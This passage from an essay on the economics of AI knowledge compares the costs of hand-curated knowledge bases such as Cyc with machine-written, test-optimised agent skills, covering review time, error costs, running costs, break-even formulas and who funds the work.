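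Somebody still has to decide which drafts are good. Sha and colleagues link every claim in these skills to an exact quotation from its source, which should make checking faster. But a quotation doesn't show that the source was right, or that its advice will help an agent. A language model also scored each skill from 1 to 5, but it gave 82% of them a 4, so the scores would give a reviewer little help in finding the bad ones. The minimum score for publication removed only about 3% of drafts.

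When machines write the drafts, the figure that matters is the cost of each correct item that people accept:

cost per correct item = (cost of a draft + cost of a review) / share of drafts that are correct and accepted

The denominator matters because people also spend time on drafts they throw away. In the earlier illustration of vetting, reviewers accepted 76 correct items out of every 100 proposals. Suppose drafts are free and each review takes 30 seconds of somebody's time at $40 an hour. A review then costs 33 cents, and a correct item costs 44 cents. All these inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how long a review takes:

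| Review | Cost of one review | Cost per correct item accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds at $40 an hour | $0.33 | $0.44 |
| 10 minutes at $40 an hour | $6.67 | $8.77 |
| 10 minutes at $120 an hour | $20.00 | $26.32 |

Anyone who follows basketball can check a fact about the NBA in 30 seconds. Checking a skill for adjusting a drug dose could easily take a specialist ten minutes, or much longer. Cyc's assertions are somewhere in between. They are short, but Lenat and Marcus explain that people check whether each one is true by default, whether it is general enough, and which contexts it belongs in. For a knowledge base with 25 million entries, the cost is $11 million in the first row of the table and $658 million in the last. Building a new Cyc with a language model can therefore cost far less than the old one or several times more, depending mostly on how carefully people check it.

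The formula also leaves out the harm done by wrong items that reviewers accept. In the same illustration, they accepted 6 wrong items along with the 76 correct ones. If each wrong item later costs $100 to find and fix, this adds $7.89 to the cost of each correct item, which is 18 times the cost of the review.

A second reviewer would then save money. If both reviewers read everything and make independent mistakes, the cost of reviewing rises from 44 to 92 cents per correct item, but the cost of mistakes falls from $7.89 to $2.49. The second reviewer saves money whenever a wrong item costs more than about $9. An error in a drug dose costs far more than that, though an error in basketball trivia probably costs less.

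### What learning costs

Lenat and Marcus accuse most AI researchers of looking for a "free lunch" in neural networks. Learning does have costs, but different people pay them at different times. The developer of a language model pays for training, the most expensive part, and recovers the money from millions of users. A hospital deciding whether to write a skill needs to consider only the price of using the model.

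Improving a skill through execution feedback adds a little to this cost. Tao and colleagues report that optimising one skill with Skill∞ used an average of 8.7 million word-fragments of input and 66,000 of output. This would cost about $9 at illustrative prices of $1 per million for input and $8 per million for output. The system had also used about as much computing power to improve its own instructions as it would to optimise 11 skills. Spread over the 83 skills in the experiment, this adds about 13%, bringing the total to a little over $10 per skill. An expert who spent three hours on a skill would cost $360.

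Extra computing can also improve results. Tao and colleagues tested this on tasks they chose because optimisation had already helped a lot on them. The pass rate rose from 12.5% without a skill to 47.5% when the optimiser could write one revision and 82.5% when it could write eight, but a typical task would gain less.

The $10 doesn't include writing the tests. If that takes a specialist a full day, it costs $960, which makes the machine's skill more expensive than the expert's. But the tests can be reused to score next year's version of the skill, or to check whether a new model still needs it. If each new version would otherwise take an expert three hours, the tests pay for themselves by the third version. Software companies often have suitable tests already, so learning is very cheap for them.

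A fair comparison also counts testing as a cost of both learning and curation. Some of the curated skills in SkillsBench made agents perform worse, and their writers could hardly have known this without testing them. An organisation that doesn't test its human-written skills saves money, but it doesn't find out whether they work.

Interpretation comes later and can cost more than either writing or optimising. Anthropic's method of translating activations into sentences would need about three million tokens of output to explain a 10,000-token transcript, which would cost $24 at the same rate of $8 per million. For an agent that completed 1,000 such tasks a day, the explanations would cost $24,000 a day, excluding the cost of having people read them. Operators would have to choose a few transcripts to examine, either themselves or with cheaper monitors.

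By comparison, a specialist can read a skill once in ten minutes for $20. This saves money but provides less information, and an operator who needs to know how an agent will follow the skill still has to pay for trials or monitoring.

Written knowledge also has a running cost, because the agent has to process it on every task. Context files made coding tasks about 20% more expensive. If a task normally costs $2, the extra 40 cents adds up to $4,000 over 10,000 tasks, about 11 times what the expert charged for three hours' work.

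### Who pays

Companies in the MCC consortium paid for Cyc's first decade. Later supporters included the US Defense Department and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. By 2005 Cycorp was selling services mainly to pay for the knowledge base, according to MIT Technology Review. This funding kept the work going through years when most investors would have given up. But Cycorp also had a reason to keep the results private, and other researchers never got the full benefit of what its customers had paid for.

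Volunteers need no wages, but there may be too few of them. At 30 seconds each, the 14 million Freebase statements offered to Wikidata would take about 117,000 hours to review. That is nearly 1,200 hours for each of a hundred volunteers, more than they could reasonably do in their evenings. A large company could have paid people $40 an hour to do the review, for a total of about $4.7 million.

Interactive teaching usually takes up the user's time and attention, as VAL's constant requests for approval did. It adds the least work when it fits into what people already do. Pathologists already read cases as part of their job, and each ripple-down rule takes them just under two minutes. If they read the same cases only to teach a machine, all of the reading time would count as teaching time too.

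Developers pay for training and most interpretability research, and they pass on some of the cost through their prices. Automatic methods also rely on work by people who may never learn that it was used. Wikipedia's editors supplied the facts that DBpedia's software extracted, and people who wrote papers, code and forum posts supplied the material for SkillCenter's machine-written skills. If those people had charged for their time, automatic methods would look more expensive.

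### Small sets and universal ones

A skill is worth its price if the extra successes it brings are worth more than it costs to write, maintain and run. Let C be the cost of writing and maintaining it for a year, g the increase in the agent's success rate, v the value of one more success, and e the extra running cost per task. The skill pays for itself within the year if the agent uses it on more than

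C / (gv − e)

tasks. Suppose a specialist spends three hours writing a skill and another hour maintaining it, at a total cost of $480. If it raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, a success is worth $20 and each task costs 40 cents more to run, the skill pays for itself after 300 tasks. If it raises the success rate by only 2 points, the extra successes are worth 40 cents per task, which only covers the running cost, so the skill never earns back the money spent on writing it.

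This favours small sets of instructions about things the model can't easily work out, for tasks that come up often. The rule that specifies the official distribution for flood estimates is a good candidate. It takes a hydrologist a few minutes to write, it rarely changes, and it greatly improved agents' results. A general overview of a code repository is a poor candidate because agents can read the code themselves and the overview goes out of date whenever the code changes.

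A larger set also makes the right item harder to find. SkillCenter has 216,938 skills, including those its builders collected from other sites, but its search covers only their titles and subject areas. Sha and colleagues found this limited search was the main obstacle to using the library, since an agent can miss a relevant skill if the words it searches for appear only in the body. A team with 20 skills could show the agent every title.

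The cost of a universal knowledge base is much harder to recover. At $8 per assertion, the 2,500 assertions that Cycorp added for a network security application would have cost $20,000, which many customers could afford. But the application also relied on Cycorp's existing general knowledge, which had cost around $200 million. Cycorp would need to spread that cost over 10,000 applications to bring each one's share down to $20,000. Language models now provide much of the same common sense for the price of a query, so few customers have a reason to help pay for a hand-written version.

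Safety research is the main exception, because a readable world-model for checking an AI system could be valuable even if no application used it. A government or foundation would have to decide what that was worth, but it might not have to pay the full cost. Gwern roughly guessed that the whole company behind Cyc could be bought for $25 million, an eighth of what Lenat said Cyc had cost to build. That is more than the $11 million for machine-written entries checked for 30 seconds each, but far less than the $658 million for entries that specialists had examined for ten minutes each.
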